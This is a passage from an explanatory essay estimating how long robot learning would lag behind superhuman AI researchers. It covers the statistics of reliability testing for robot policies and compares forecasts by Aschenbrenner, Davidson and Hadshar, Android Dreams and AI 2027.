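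Better statistics can reduce the number of attempts needed. According to *Physical AI*, a sequential test, which stops as soon as the evidence is clear, needs up to 32% fewer. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes a test that cut attempts by about 45% by scoring how far the robot got instead of only whether it succeeded. In one comparison, 18 scored attempts gave as much evidence as 80 yes-or-no ones. Combining real attempts with simulated ones reduces the number needed by up to a quarter, but only when the two agree closely. These methods already exist, so a threefold gain in what researchers learn from each robot-hour looks achievable, at least for comparisons between mediocre policies. Partial scores help less near 99% success, where almost every attempt is a complete success. Learned world models can screen out the worst policies before these tests, but they aren't accurate enough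 to replace the tests.

Adding robots speeds up reliability testing, since 100 stations could make 3,000 attempts in 15 minutes. But the reliability calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, and *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may share a set-up, an operator or one long run of the machine. If all 100 stations are in one hall with the same lighting, 3,000 successes show little about how well the robots would work in a sunlit kitchen.

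*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* points out that the evidence that a policy works with new objects depends on how many objects the researchers tried, not how many attempts they made. The same is true of homes. To show with 95% confidence that a home robot would fail in fewer than 1% of homes, a company would have to test it in 299 randomly chosen homes without a failure. Figure tested its robots in 30. Even if they had succeeded in every one, they could still have failed in up to 9.5% of homes, at the same confidence level. Organising visits to 299 homes takes weeks, and a company has to repeat much of this work after a major change to the policy.

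A superhuman researcher might avoid some of this testing. The formula treats the policy as a black box, whereas engineers understand steel well enough to calculate the load a bridge can carry without testing 3,000 copies. If automated researchers understood their policies that well, or could divide each job into parts they had already tested separately, they might need far fewer attempts. Nobody can do this yet for a neural network that handles objects, and learning how would itself take research.

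### Published estimates of the lag

If robot learning sped up tenfold, as Aschenbrenner expects progress in AI algorithms to, the ten-year programme would take one year, which is close to the favourable case in the model. Testing and production could then take up most of the few years' delay he allows. But he reached the tenfold figure by considering how much more effectively researchers could use chips, and he doesn't make a separate estimate for robots. He writes that people may still be getting haircuts as usual while AI research accelerates, because robotics might not yet be worked out.

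Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note from Forethought, also expect robots to come later than superhuman AI and to improve more slowly at first. They think AI will automate thinking before physical work because thinking involves a narrower range of tasks, there is more data about it, and it avoids the complications of the physical world. They estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and that the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles in a year or less. For robot technology, they suggest a doubling time of one to four years.

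That range comes from changes in robot prices. Goldman Sachs estimated that robot costs had recently fallen by 40% a year, which halves them in about 1.4 years. It had previously forecast falls of 15–20% a year, or a halving every three to four years. Making robots ten times as cost-effective would take between three and thirteen years at the present pace. But a cheaper arm doesn't insert pins any better, so price trends are weak evidence about progress in robot learning. They also reflect the pace of human researchers, which automated ones are supposed to exceed.

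Davidson and Hadshar assume in a footnote that total research on robots doubles whenever the number of robots does, because more robots provide more data and allow more experiments. They also estimate that, with today's technology and plentiful AI labour, the number of robots could double in about a year. If the fleet in the earlier model started at twice today's size and then doubled every year, the three years of robot time would take about one year instead of one and a half, and the whole programme would take 2.1 years instead of 2.6.

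Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to direct human workers before robots are ready, raising physical output perhaps tenfold. Part of this increase would come from office workers moving into manual jobs. Some of them could reset scenes, repair arms and record demonstrations, which would ease the staff shortage that a large fleet of research robots would face. They also expect that producing millions of perfected humanoids would take years, but that is a separate constraint that begins once the robots work.

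They call their work a rough note and are not confident in its conclusions. A reader of the LessWrong version of *The Industrial Explosion* objected that its forecast was systematically too slow and underrated superintelligence. Much of that disagreement is about how quickly machines could copy themselves, which doesn't settle how quickly they could learn.

*Android Dreams* (2025) is a scenario for the next 20 years of robotics. Its author had spent a year building AI for robots at Tesla's humanoid project, Optimus, and at Dyna Robotics. The author drew on *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*, but describes robotics as the hardest area of AI. In the announcement reproduced in *Research Notes*, the author predicts embodied general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do general physical work through a robot, by 2031. By 2045, the author predicts, there will be more robots than people, and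 AI-controlled robots will account for half of the world's GDP.

The delay implied by a 2031 date for capable robots depends on when superhuman AI researchers appear. If they appeared in 2028, the delay would be about three years, which fits Aschenbrenner's estimate. If they appeared in 2031, there would be no delay. *Android Dreams* also bases its prediction on research strategies that already existed in 2025, so the prediction doesn't depend on superhuman researchers the way the other forecasts do. *Android Dreams* differs much more from *AI 2027* on what happens after robots can do the work. It allows 14 years for robots to outnumber people, whereas in *AI 2027* they already overcrowd the special economic zones about a year after factories reach a million robots a month.
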